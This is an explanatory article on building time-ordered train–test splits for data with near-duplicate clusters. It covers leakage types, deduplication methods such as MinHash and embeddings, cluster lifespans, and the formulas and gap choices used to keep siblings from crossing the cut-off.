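# Time-ordered train–test splits for data with clusters of near-duplicate examples

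## Train–test splits, near-duplicate clusters and leakage

A train–test split divides a dataset into a training set, which a model learns from, and a test set, which developers keep out of training and use to score the model. Most often they use a random split, which assigns each example by chance, regardless of its date or its relation to other examples.

A random split works when the examples are unrelated. Many datasets, though, contain groups of almost identical examples produced within a few minutes or weeks of each other, and a random split scatters each group across the training and test sets. The model is then tested on slight variations of its training examples, so its score overstates its performance in use. A common remedy is the time-ordered split, which trains on examples dated before a cut-off and tests on examples dated after it. This removes part of the problem, but how much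 depends on the data.

### What a test score is for

Developers already know the test answers, so a test score is useful only as an estimate of how the model will do on new examples. For this reason, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, require the test set to stay completely unseen during training.

Test examples must be kept out of training, and they must also relate to the training data in the way that future examples will. Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads scans of new patients. If the test set contains second scans of patients whose first scans are in the training set, the score measures how well the model reads scans of patients it trained on.

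Statisticians express this condition as independence. Two examples are independent if knowing the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to the other, beyond what it teaches about the general pattern. Scans of two strangers are nearly independent, unlike two scans of one tumour. When all the examples are independent and future ones will come from the same source, a random test set fairly represents future data. Otherwise the test set resembles the training set too closely, and a model can score well by interpolating between similar training examples. *Splytters* (2026), a paper on software for building harder splits, describes this weakness as well documented.

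A bad split can change which model looks best, as well as how good it looks. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) tested six models on fuel records logged once a second on a Canadian coast guard ship. Under a random split, nearly every test record had its neighbours in time in the training set. All six models scored about as well on the test set as on the training set, which would normally reassure a developer. When the models were trained on the earliest 80% of the records and tested on the rest, the training and test scores of the tree-based models differed sharply, and the ranking of the two model families reversed.

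### Near-duplicates, clusters and siblings

A near-duplicate is an example that differs from another only in details such as names, formatting or a few words. A cluster is a group of near-duplicates with a common origin, such as one template, author session, commit or event. Members of the same cluster are called siblings. Near-duplicates often outnumber exact copies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a duplicate rate of 5.81% for byte-for-byte matching and 31.32% for a method that tolerates small differences, measured on 13,197 user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models.

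Near-duplicates can come from a prompt template, which a user writes once and sends repeatedly with new text pasted in. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, looked for such templates in WildChat by counting recurring seven-word sequences in opening prompts. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. Removing all the near-duplicates cut their English data from 478,498 conversations to 384,336. Attack prompts are often templates too, with one role-play story and a slot for the forbidden request. Safety datasets can also repeat questions because researchers put each one to several models. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), 16 models answered every question, so one adversarial question can appear in 16 rows, and in more when researchers apply different attack techniques to it.

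**Lines of code from one commit.** A commit is a set of changes saved to a project's history in one step. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tracked how long 32.5 million lines in 120 repositories lasted. Lines from one commit can differ in their text, so they are near-duplicates only in a loose sense. But Gurov's prediction models used up to 196 features, many of which described the commit, the file, the author and the repository, and lines from one commit are nearly identical on those features. Of the lines that were added in one commit and later disappeared, two thirds disappeared together in a single later commit.

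Forecasting questions can be near-duplicates that differ only in a threshold or a date. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and whether the candidate will win by at least 5%. A yes to the second question implies a yes to the first. ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new questions about future events, can repeat the same underlying question in several releases and, for questions built from statistical series, with several resolution dates (the days on which the answer becomes known). One sample described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) had 400 combinations of question and date but only 355 distinct questions.

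### Why siblings are close in time

Examples in a cluster usually have similar dates, because whatever makes them alike tends to happen quickly, though the definition of a cluster doesn't require this. For example, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces much of the traffic from the heaviest WildChat users to large numbers of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation. This looks more like a program than a person chatting. Someone trying out variants of an attack prompt produces a similar but smaller set of prompts in an evening.

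Publication in batches has the same effect. *Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* (2025) points out that designers of the role-playing game Pathfinder release monsters together in rulebooks and often base new monsters on existing ones. A designer can copy from a much older book, so copying is less tied to publication date than the other causes of clusters.

Sometimes a single event produces a whole cluster. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an event on the prediction market Kalshi contains several yes-or-no markets, each a possible answer to the same question. During an election campaign, a question set gains many questions about the election's margins and thresholds, and these stop appearing after the campaign ends.

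Examples recorded close together in time can form a cluster even when their content gives no reason to group them. Apicella and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model had to identify, from recordings of brain activity, what kind of object a person was looking at. The experimenters had shown all the pictures of each kind in one unbroken block, and the split put recordings from every block in both the training and test sets. The model did very well, but another team later showed the pictures in random order and could not reproduce the result, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise the block.

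*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a rough indication of how strongly near-duplicates cluster in time, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated an average of 20% of the prompts between November 2024 and April 2025. The overlap between months was smaller: 7.3% of the December prompts reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Most repetition seems to occur within a month, with some carrying over to the next. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two measurements differ in kind.

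### Two different faults

Leakage occurs when information that reaches the model in training makes its test score higher than its performance in the intended use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives the standard classification, which has eight types, and collects reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. It defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data and is absent from the population their claim is about.

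| Family | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
| | Joint preprocessing | Steps such as filling in missing values draw on the whole dataset |
| | Joint feature selection | Researchers pick the input variables with the test data in view |
| | Duplicates | The same record may sit on both sides |
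| Illegitimate features | Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away, as when a blood-pressure drug serves to predict high blood pressure |
| Test set from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | Test data come from before the training data, though the task is to predict the future |
| | Non-independence | Training and test examples come from the same people or units |
| | Sampling bias | The test set covers only part of the population in the claim |

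Near-duplicates fall between two rows of this table, duplicates and non-independence. An exact copy counts as a duplicate, and a program can find it by comparing files. That comparison misses a copy with a few altered words, so such a copy belongs under non-independence. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series datasets, separates the two problems for this reason. It first tests for identical series, then checks whether the same subject, device or recording session contributed to both sides of the split.

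Temporal leakage can occur even between examples that don't resemble each other. For example, a forecasting model might train on questions from June and be tested on a question from March about who will win an election. If a June question about the new president's cabinet names the winner, the model can learn the answer to the March question from it, even though the two questions share no template or author. Yuan and colleagues guard against this by training only on questions whose answers were known before the first validation question came out.

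A random split of clustered, dated data causes both non-independence and temporal leakage. Suppose a dataset of attack prompts runs from January to December and includes ten variants of one prompt, all posted on the same day in March. If 80% of the data goes to training, about eight variants land in the training set and two in the test set, so those two are not independent of the training data. The training set also contains prompts from April to December, including techniques that nobody had tried in March. For a filter meant to catch future attacks, this is temporal leakage.

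Each fault can occur without the other. Putting all ten variants in the test set keeps the siblings together but leaves the later prompts in the training set. If the developer cuts the data at noon on that Monday, no training example is later than any test example, but training on the morning's variants still helps the model on the afternoon's. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes software for medical data, also treats overlapping subjects and looking ahead in time as separate mechanisms, with a different way of splitting the data for each.

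In the code-line study, non-independence between training and test examples caused most of the inflation in the score. Gurov trained a classifier to predict which lines would disappear within ninety days, and divided the lines of one half-year between training and test by file. It reached an AUC of 0.92. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) Gurov did not believe the figure. Every feature was known on the day a line was written, so no input came from the future, but commits often touch several files, and lines from the same commit had ended up in both training and test. The split also mixed dates within the half-year, which could also have raised the AUC. In a later comparison, however, keeping each commit's lines together removed most of the excess even though the dates stayed mixed.

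### When dependence is not leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan count non-independence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns a population with "the same dependence structure". For example, a hospital that wants to follow its existing patients may fairly test a model on their later scans. Similarly, the test set for a filter meant only to catch reuse of known attack templates should include known templates.

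Users of Chatbot Arena repeat some of last month's prompts, so a realistic test set for next month would contain some repeats, at about the rate users send them. A random split usually produces far more, because the test set can include near-duplicates of training prompts sent within the same hour as well as those sent weeks later.

A split can also be too strict for its purpose. Gurov's scores were lowest when entire repositories were held out, but that split measured something different, namely how well a model carries over to projects it has never seen. Similarly, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that classifiers of malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test data shared sources and 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. The right figure depends on where the prompts in use will come from.

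Apicella and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can diagnose leakage from the data without knowing the task. If the goal is only to label a fixed set of examples, much of what looks like leakage is legitimate. They also complain that the taxonomy above mixes leakage with biased evaluation, because an unrepresentative test set distorts the score without passing information to the model. That is a reasonable objection to the row on sampling bias, but it doesn't apply to near-duplicate clusters, because a training example from the same cluster does carry information about the test example's answer.

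### Random, grouped and time-ordered splits

A random split ignores both the dates of examples and which ones are near-duplicates of each other. Drawing it again does not help. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) shows this for a benchmark of scanned documents, where two separate portions of the data overlap with the training set at nearly the same rate: 35.19% of the test set and 35.38% of the validation set have a duplicate or near-duplicate in training.

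A grouped split keeps each cluster, or each unit such as a user or device, on one side of the split. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports that about 61% of test rows in its purchase records had item text already present in training under a random shuffle, and none did under a grouped split. Grouping can lower scores substantially. In *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026), a classifier that worked from the sensor readings attached to photographs of diseased crops fell from 0.885 to 0.653, on a scale from 0 to 1, when each series of photographs stayed together. Grouping also requires knowing which examples belong together, and most datasets come without such labels. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) describes a test for flattery in AI tutors whose designers could split by family of question because they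 had written the families themselves.

A time-ordered split, also called a chronological or temporal split, trains on examples dated before a cut-off and tests on examples dated after it. It needs only dates and directly addresses temporal leakage. It keeps a cluster of near-duplicates together only if all of the cluster's examples fall on the same side of the cut-off. Developers can combine it with grouping. For example, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting models, assigns whole events to training if they closed before 1 March 2026 and to evaluation if they opened on or after that day. It leaves out events that were open across that boundary.

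## Finding near-duplicate clusters and measuring how long they last

Since most datasets lack cluster labels, developers have to infer clusters from the examples. They usually start with quick checks for exact copies, then look for edited copies and paraphrases, add what they know about each example's source, and join the matching pairs into clusters. They can then measure each cluster's lifespan from the dates of its examples.

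### Exact copies

Developers first normalise the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces. They then compute a hash of each text, a short code that is always the same for the same input. Sorting the texts by hash puts copies next to each other without comparing every pair.

How much text to remove before comparing examples depends on the data. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, examined VulRepair, a dataset of functions with security flaws and their repairs. Each function begins with a tag for the type of flaw. They found 796 samples in both the training and test sets when they included the tags in the comparison, and 923 when they ignored them, because some functions appeared twice under different types of flaw.

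Hashing misses duplicates if any difference remains after normalisation, even an imperceptible one. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026), which audits collections of baby sounds, reports 13 pairs of recordings with identical waveforms but different hashes, because re-exporting had changed the files.

Exact matching also misses the same real-world question in different words, as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Their audit of OpenForesight, a set of forecasting questions, checked only for exact matches between the training and test portions and found none. Since writers of forecasting questions often produce reworded variants, this is weak evidence that the portions share no questions.

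### Edited copies

To find edited copies, a program breaks each text into overlapping sequences of words or characters and measures how many sequences two texts share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of sequences from the two texts, it is the number of sequences in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "Please translate the following letter into French for my aunt" and "Please translate the following letter into German for my aunt" each have ten words and therefore eight three-word sequences. The changed word appears in three of the eight, so the sentences share the other five. Together they contain 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 different sequences, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 5/11, or about 0.45.

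With single words instead of three-word sequences, J would be 9/11, or 0.82. With runs of seven characters, counting spaces, it would be 43/67, or 0.64. At a threshold of 0.8, this pair would count as near-duplicates on single words but not on the other two measures, so a threshold means little unless the unit is stated with it. One changed word also lowers J much less in a long document.

A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash reduces the work by applying a hash function to every sequence in a text and keeping only the smallest result. The smallest result over both texts in a pair is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences, and the texts have the same minimum exactly when that result comes from a sequence they share. The probability that their minimums match is therefore J. Repeating this with k different hash functions and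 taking the fraction of matches gives an estimate of J with a standard error of √(J(1−J)/k).

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web text, uses 64 hash functions, so the standard error is about 0.06 when J is 0.5. The program divides the 64 values into 16 bands of four and compares two texts only if they agree on at least one whole band. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − J⁴)¹⁶, or 12% when J is 0.3, 64% when it is 0.5 and over 99.9% when it is 0.8. (The paper gives the last figure as 98.4%, apparently by mistake.) The program then calculates the exact similarity of each candidate pair and keeps those at 0.8 or above. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that in a similar procedure, the exact calculation prevents false matches but cannot recover pairs that the banding missed.

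Real copies can also have a similarity far below 0.8. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues had people label every reprinted article on the front pages of hundreds of American newspapers for a few days in 1930, 1955 and 1974. Two printings of the same wire story had an average similarity of 0.30 on three-word sequences, because editors had cut the stories and the scanning software had misread letters. In 19% of the pairs, the two printings shared no ten-word sequence.

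### Paraphrases

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Developers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. This comparison can find near-duplicate pairs that share few words.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used embeddings to search the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for equivalents of benchmark problems. Two standard filters, MinHash with a threshold of 0.8 and a check for shared 13-word sequences, together removed 0.09% of the confirmed pairs for one programming benchmark and none for another. Checking more matches per problem also uncovered more duplicates. For CodeForces, a set of competition problems, the closest match was a true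 duplicate for 28.4% of problems, but 75.9% had one in the top 100 matches from each training dataset.

Spiesberger and colleagues define duplicates more broadly than the near-duplicates in a cluster. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. Two teachers can independently set the same exercise years apart. Such a pair can still inflate a score, but the two items have no common origin, so there is no reason to expect them to be close in time.

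How well embeddings find near-duplicates depends on the model. Silcock and colleagues scored each method by how well its clusters agreed with the hand-made ones, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. MinHash scored 73.7, and an embedding model trained on labelled reprints scored 91.5. An off-the-shelf embedding model scored only 70 because it was designed to measure similarity of meaning, and two reporters' accounts of the same fire are similar in meaning without being copies. Whether to cluster such articles anyway depends on the task. For a model that predicts the outcome of events, two articles on the same event probably belong in the same cluster.

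### Records of origin

Some siblings are easier to find from recorded fields, such as author, session, commit, template or source event, than from text. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 262,276 Reddit posts, of which 113,081 were artificial variants made by swapping synonyms and deleting words. Under a random split, MinHash flagged 29.1% of the test posts as near-duplicates of training posts, while tracing the variants back to their originals linked 50.2% of the test posts to the training set. Of the test posts that MinHash did not flag, 30% had such a link.

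They had to infer each variant's original from text similarity, because nobody had recorded it when making the variants. The merged file had also lost its author names and timestamps, so they couldn't check for posts by the same person or from the same thread. Anyone combining datasets should keep those columns, since they are hard to reconstruct later.

Grouping examples by their records can also produce the wrong clusters. Sarfati and colleagues found 429 cases of one question number appearing in two portions of OpenForesight, but the questions were different in every case because the numbers restarted in each portion. In the audit of baby sounds, no labelled group crossed the split, yet five pairs of clips that did cross it were overlapping slices of one long recording, which the labels did not identify.

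### Choosing a threshold

Many text pipelines use a Jaccard threshold of about 0.8, largely by convention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 0.95 for comparisons within the training data and 0.80 when one of the texts belongs to a test. The lower threshold is sensible for building splits too, because a false match loses data if the developer deletes one of the pair, but in a grouped split it only puts two unrelated examples on the same side.

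The best way to set a threshold is to read pairs on both sides of it. A developer might take 50 pairs from each of several similarity bands and count the real duplicates in each. Spiesberger and colleagues did this on a larger scale by having a language model label the pairs, after checking it against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The share of real duplicates rose from almost none in the lowest bands they sampled to between 60% and 85% above a cosine similarity of 0.8, so no cut-off in that range cleanly separates duplicates from other pairs.

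Inspecting the pairs that a detection program matched can reveal false matches, but not how many duplicates the program missed. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, inspected 200 matched pairs of files and judged every one correct, which is good evidence that the program made few false matches.

Thresholds don't carry over well between datasets. When Silcock and colleagues applied the MinHash settings they had tuned on old newspapers to modern web text, they got 40 times as many duplicate pairs as with their embedding model, and many of the MinHash pairs were false. A quick test is to move the threshold and see how much changes. After Boulila and colleagues rebuilt their split to keep variants with their originals, 174 of 22,380 test posts still had a cosine similarity above 0.90 to a training post, and 65 had one above 0.98. Leaving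 out everything that either MinHash or the embeddings flagged changed their main score by less than 0.001, so the exact threshold hardly affected that score.

Even careful deduplication misses some duplicates. Other researchers had already removed 286 duplicated test images from a popular image benchmark to make ciFAIR-10, but Whitton (2025), in *Watertight Data Splits*, found another 192. Whitton concludes that no single measure finds all duplicates.

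### Joining pairs into clusters

The simplest way to form clusters is to link every matching pair and treat everything connected by a chain of links as one cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same cluster, even if A and C look nothing alike. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates this problem with a picture of a cat that turns into a dog through a series of changes, each small enough for the images before and after it to count as near-duplicates.

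Sometimes such a chain is real. *CleanPatrick* (2025) gives the example of video, where neighbouring frames are near-duplicates but the first and last frames may not be, and still recommends chaining. This is right for a train–test split. If frame 50 is in the training set and frame 51 is in the test set, the model has an unfair advantage on frame 51, even if frame 1 is very different.

*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) reports that a single false link can join unrelated clusters into one very large one. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) describes four false clusters of 50 to 60 documents each in a Russian test collection, all produced by chaining. Combining several methods makes false merges more likely, because an error in any one method spreads through the links from the others. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component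 Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites earlier work on matching records for this risk. Linking by author is especially risky, since one prolific author can connect years of unrelated work.

There are several ways to limit chaining:

- *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of discarded computer hardware, builds each group around one central image and admits only images close to that centre.
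- *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) describes a method that removes the weakest link in a cluster, again and again, until even its two least similar members are reasonably close.
- *Entity Resolution in Practice* compares up to three typical members from each of two clusters before merging them, and blocks the merger if any of those pairs fails.

All of these can also break a real chain of near-duplicates and put its members on opposite sides of the split. In *E-Waste-Bench*, 75% of test images would have a group mate in training under a random split, and none do under the grouped split. But this counts only group mates as the method defined them, and an image just too far from a group's centre to be included can still closely resemble a member at its edge. For a split, it seems safer to chain freely, inspect the largest clusters, and break up only those that turn out to be mistakes.

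### How common duplicates are

Concern about duplicates in code datasets goes back to Lopes and colleagues, who found large numbers of near-copies on GitHub. Allamanis then measured ten datasets used to train models of code. Their builders had already tried to remove exact copies, yet the share of files that were redundant near-copies still ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%. In one large collection of Java code, a random split by file would have left 24.1% of test files with a duplicate in training. Keeping each project on one side of the split reduced this to 8.9%.

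More recent datasets have the same problem. Li, Bui and colleagues (*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, 2025) checked seven public datasets that pair vulnerable functions with their fixed versions, and cut 304,726 pairs to 100,745. Most of the reduction came from 180,241 pairs whose "fixed" code was the same as the vulnerable code, rather than from repeated examples. Nearly all of these pairs were in one dataset, BigVul. Another 973 pairs had vulnerable code that matched the fixed code of a different pair.

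Repeated pairs made up 22,767 of the removals, or 7.5% of the original total, though the rate was 54% in the CVEfixes dataset. These figures are minimums because the team stripped only spaces and line breaks before comparing, so a copy with one renamed variable counted as new. The team also found that 69.8% of PrimeVul, a benchmark discussed later, appears in another dataset, DiverseVul.

The VulRepair dataset combines BigVul and CVEfixes, which share many samples. Yadav and Wilson found that 1,593 of its 6,776 training samples repeated others in the training set. After they removed repeats within each set, 796 of the remaining 1,615 test samples, about half, were also in the training set. The best-known model built on this dataset had a reported accuracy of 44%. Its accuracy averaged 9% when they removed the samples found in both sets from the training set, and 13% when they removed them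 from the test set instead.

The rate of near-duplicates can vary widely within a dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that about 35% of test items in a dataset of scanned documents have a near-duplicate in the training set. The rate is 82% for specification sheets and 69% for invoices, which organisations produce from templates, while almost no handwritten pages have a near-duplicate.

### Measuring lifespans

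A cluster's lifespan is the time between its first and last members. Developers can compare lifespans with a candidate gap, the period they might leave unused between the training and test data. A cluster with a lifespan shorter than the gap cannot have members on both sides of it, so developers can assess the gap by calculating the share of examples in such clusters.

The share of clusters that are short-lived can be very different from the share of files they contain. *From Attachments to SEO* (2023) sorts PDF files that lure people into clicking harmful links into 44 clusters by appearance. It reports that 77% of the clusters were active for at most 60 days, counting only the days on which a file arrived. By the paper's dates, only 10 of the 44 clusters lasted 60 days or less from first file to last, and those 10 contained 50 of about 171,600 files.

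| Candidate gap | Clusters no longer than the gap | Files in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 of 44 | 20 (0.01%) |
| 60 days | 10 of 44 | 50 (0.03%) |
| 120 days | 22 of 44 | about 77,900 (45%) |

Even these lifespans are probably underestimates. Eight clusters, including the four largest, end on 23 June 2021, the last date in the data, so they most likely continued after collection stopped. Two of them account for nearly all the files in the bottom row, so the true share there could be much lower.

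News wire stories are at the other extreme. A reprinted article appeared 6.3 times on average in the days that Silcock and colleagues labelled by hand, and their embedding model found an average of 6.4 in a collection of 10 million articles, which suggests that nearly all reprinting happened within a day or so. MinHash gave an average of 11.6 on the same collection, probably because false links merged separate stories. Such links distort lifespans even more than sizes, since one false match between a story from March and another from November creates a cluster that appears to last eight months. It is therefore worth reading the longest-lived clusters before relying on their dates.

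Some clusters stop and start again. *GEOHunter* (2026) tracks promotional articles that a network of accounts posted to influence the answers of AI search tools. Accounts often copied an article to another platform within an hour, but they reused the same title templates for months. For one client, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles between June 2024 and September 2026, in four campaigns separated by more than thirty days. Treating each campaign as its own cluster would give shorter lifespans and hide the template's reuse. It helps to record the longest gap within each cluster as well as its total duration.

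A second measurement works without clustering. For each example, a program finds the most similar example from a day earlier, a week earlier, a month earlier and so on, then averages the similarity at each time gap. It should search the same number of examples at every gap, because a larger pool tends to contain a closer match by chance. If clusters are short-lived, the average drops quickly and then levels off, and the point where it levels off shows roughly how long siblings keep appearing. A later rise means something recurs, such as an annual event. A few persistent templates can have little effect on the average, so it is also worth plotting the share of examples with a match above the threshold.

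If almost all examples are in clusters shorter than the gap the developer can leave between training and test data, as with the wire stories, a time-ordered split with that gap will separate very few near-duplicates. If many are in long or recurring clusters, as with the PDF files, the developer also needs to group examples by cluster. Code often has long or recurring clusters. Allamanis recommends training on older code and testing on newer code where dates are available, but warns that duplicates still need checking, because a programmer can paste old code into a new file at any time.

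## Building a time-ordered split

A developer building a time-ordered split has to choose a date for each example, a cut-off and the length of any gap. The developer makes the same choices again for the validation set and for every additional cut-off.

### Choosing the timestamp

An example can have several dates. Someone writes an attack prompt on one day, a researcher collects it on another, and an annotator labels it on a third. A forecasting question also has a resolution date. These dates can be months apart, so the split depends on which one you sort by.

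The creation date is usually best for keeping near-duplicates together, because siblings tend to be created around the same time. Collection dates can separate them. If a team scrapes a forum in June and again in December, a prompt from May that the first scrape missed gets a December date, and it may land in the test set while its siblings are in the training set. When a news page gives no date, *Forecast-Dojo* falls back on the day a crawler saved the article. This safely hides later news from a forecaster, since a crawler can't save an article before it exists, but it could separate copies of the same article.

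When a label depends on later events, each example needs one date for its inputs and another for its label. Gurov's models predicted whether a line of code would disappear within ninety days, so nobody knows the label of a line written on 1 May until 30 July, and a developer training a model on 1 June could not have used it. Both dates must fall before the cut-off for a training example, and the inputs must be dated after it for a test example.

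Sorting by start date can also skew the test set when a dataset contains only finished cases. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) first considered sorting clinical trials this way. Because the data included only trials that had ended, a recently started trial could appear only if it was short, so short trials would have been over-represented in the test set. Sorting by completion date instead reduced the difference between training and test data.

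Some datasets have no usable dates. Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues (2026), in *INTENT*, a benchmark for predicting what users do next, examined 59 families of public datasets and found that 19 had no calendar time that put events in order. Some grocery datasets number a shopper's baskets instead of dating them. The publisher of the largest public bank dataset added random noise to the dates to protect its clients. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) describes intensive-care and clickstream records in which the clock starts at zero for each patient or learner, so you can't tell which of two patients came first.

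### Where to cut

Developers should choose the cut-off before they score any model. Scores vary between periods, so anyone who tries several cut-offs and reports the one with the best score has in effect tuned on the test set.

Kvist and colleagues had five datasets with no date common to all of them, so they used the same rule to choose a cut-off for each. They aimed to put 80% of the rows in training and accepted anything from 75% to 85%. The candidate cut-offs were the boundaries between months, or between days if the data covered 62 days or less, and they used the midpoint of the acceptable candidates. The test periods ran from 2 days for a video app to 377 days for Amazon reviews. They point out that a difference in scores between those two may reflect the length of the test period as much as the platform.

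A rule based only on the number of rows can split a burst. For example, a cut-off on 15 March would split an attack campaign that runs from 10 to 20 March, but moving it to 1 March would keep the campaign together. For the Pathfinder monsters, the natural cut-off is between two rulebooks. A developer can use this kind of knowledge to choose the cut-off, provided it comes from the data's history and not from the models' scores.

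The test period also has to be long enough. Google's guidance for developers of online systems gives the example of training on days 1 to 29 and evaluating on day 30. According to the guidance, splitting by time works best with tens of millions of examples, because in smaller projects the training and test data end up quite different.

### How many siblings still cross the cut-off

A time-ordered split works well for short-lived clusters. Only clusters that are active at the cut-off can have members on both sides, so few test examples have near-duplicates in the training set.

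Suppose that new clusters start at a steady rate, each lasts L days with its members spread evenly over that time, and the test window covers the W days after the cut-off, where W is longer than L. The cluster of a test example dated t days after the cut-off is equally likely to have begun at any point in the L days before that example. If t is at least L, the cluster began after the cut-off and has no members in training. If t is less than L, the cluster began before the cut-off with probability (L − t)/L.

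This probability falls steadily from 1 at the cut-off to 0 after L days, so it averages one half over the first L days of the test window. Those days make up a fraction L/W of the window. The share of test examples whose cluster began before the cut-off is therefore

(L/W) × ½ = L/(2W).

With seven-day clusters and a 90-day test window, the share is 7/180, or 3.9%. If some clusters last less than seven days and none last longer, the share is lower.

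If a random split puts 80% of the data in training, a test example from a cluster of five will have at least one sibling in the training set 99.84% of the time. Each of its four siblings has a 20% chance of landing in the test set, so the probability that all four do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

A gap lowers the share further. If the test window starts g days after the end of the training data, with g shorter than L, only test examples dated between g and L days after the cut-off can have siblings in training. Adding up the probability (L − t)/L over that stretch and dividing by W gives

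(L − g)²/(2LW),

which reaches zero when g equals L.

| Gap, with 7-day clusters and a 90-day test window | Test examples in a cluster begun before the cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9% |
| 1 day | 2.9% |
| 3 days | 1.3% |
| 5 days | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 0 |

These figures depend on the assumptions. If most members of a cluster appear near its end, the share without a gap can approach L/W, twice the value in the formula. A burst of new clusters just before the cut-off also raises this share. The test window must also be longer than the clusters. With seven-day clusters and a one-day test window, as in Google's example, about 93% of test examples would belong to a cluster that began before the cut-off.

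Searching the training set for near-duplicates of each test example is therefore a useful check on the finished split. If the formula gives 4% but the search finds matches for 15% of test examples, the dates of the matches help explain why. Matches from short-lived clusters should all fall in the first L days of the test window. A later match, such as one in the tenth week, means that some clusters recur or last longer than the developer thought.

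### How long a gap to leave

The gap between the training and test periods should be at least as long as most clusters last, but it may need to be longer. If labels take time to arrive, the training data have to end early enough for the last label to be known before the test period starts. If the model's inputs summarise past data, such as the average over the previous week, the first test inputs will include data from the training period unless the gap is at least a week long.

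*MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on hourly series such as electricity use and traffic, sets the gap at 168 hours, which is both the furthest ahead that any label extends and the furthest back that any input extends. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a study of alerts from a network intrusion detection system, uses a much shorter gap, removing everything within 30 minutes on either side of the cut-off.

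A gap can remove only a small share of the data. For example, two 168-hour gaps use up 3.4% of a 10,000-hour series. But the lost data may be the most useful. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) argues that training examples close to the test period are worth more than older ones, because the world has changed less since then. If the developer shortens the training period to make room for a gap, the model loses its most recent examples. Starting the test later instead keeps those examples, but the model is then older when it is tested.

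Either way, the score will be slightly too low for a model that goes into use the day after training, but few models are used that soon. Google recommends splitting by time partly because it reproduces the delay between training and use. A gap between the training and test data does not distort the score if it is no longer than that delay.

If the data has cluster labels, a developer can drop only the clusters that cross the cut-off and do without most of the gap. A gap does little to separate clusters that span more time than the gap itself. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, for example, 75% of loans had records on both sides of the cut-off.

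### Splitting forecasting questions

Researchers who train language models to forecast events had to work out most of these details, because their questions stay open for weeks and come in closely related series.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, used questions from five forecasting platforms and a cut-off of 1 June 2023. All test questions opened on or after that date, and all training and validation questions had resolved before it. They discarded any question that was open across the cut-off. This left 3,762 questions for training, 840 for validation and 914 for testing.

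Splitting by opening date alone would have allowed temporal leakage. For example, a question that opens in March might ask whether the central bank will cut interest rates by the end of September, and resolve as yes on 18 September. With a June cut-off, that question goes into the training set, and knowing its answer gives the model an unfair advantage on a July test question about mortgage rates. To prevent this, every training question has to resolve before the first test forecast.

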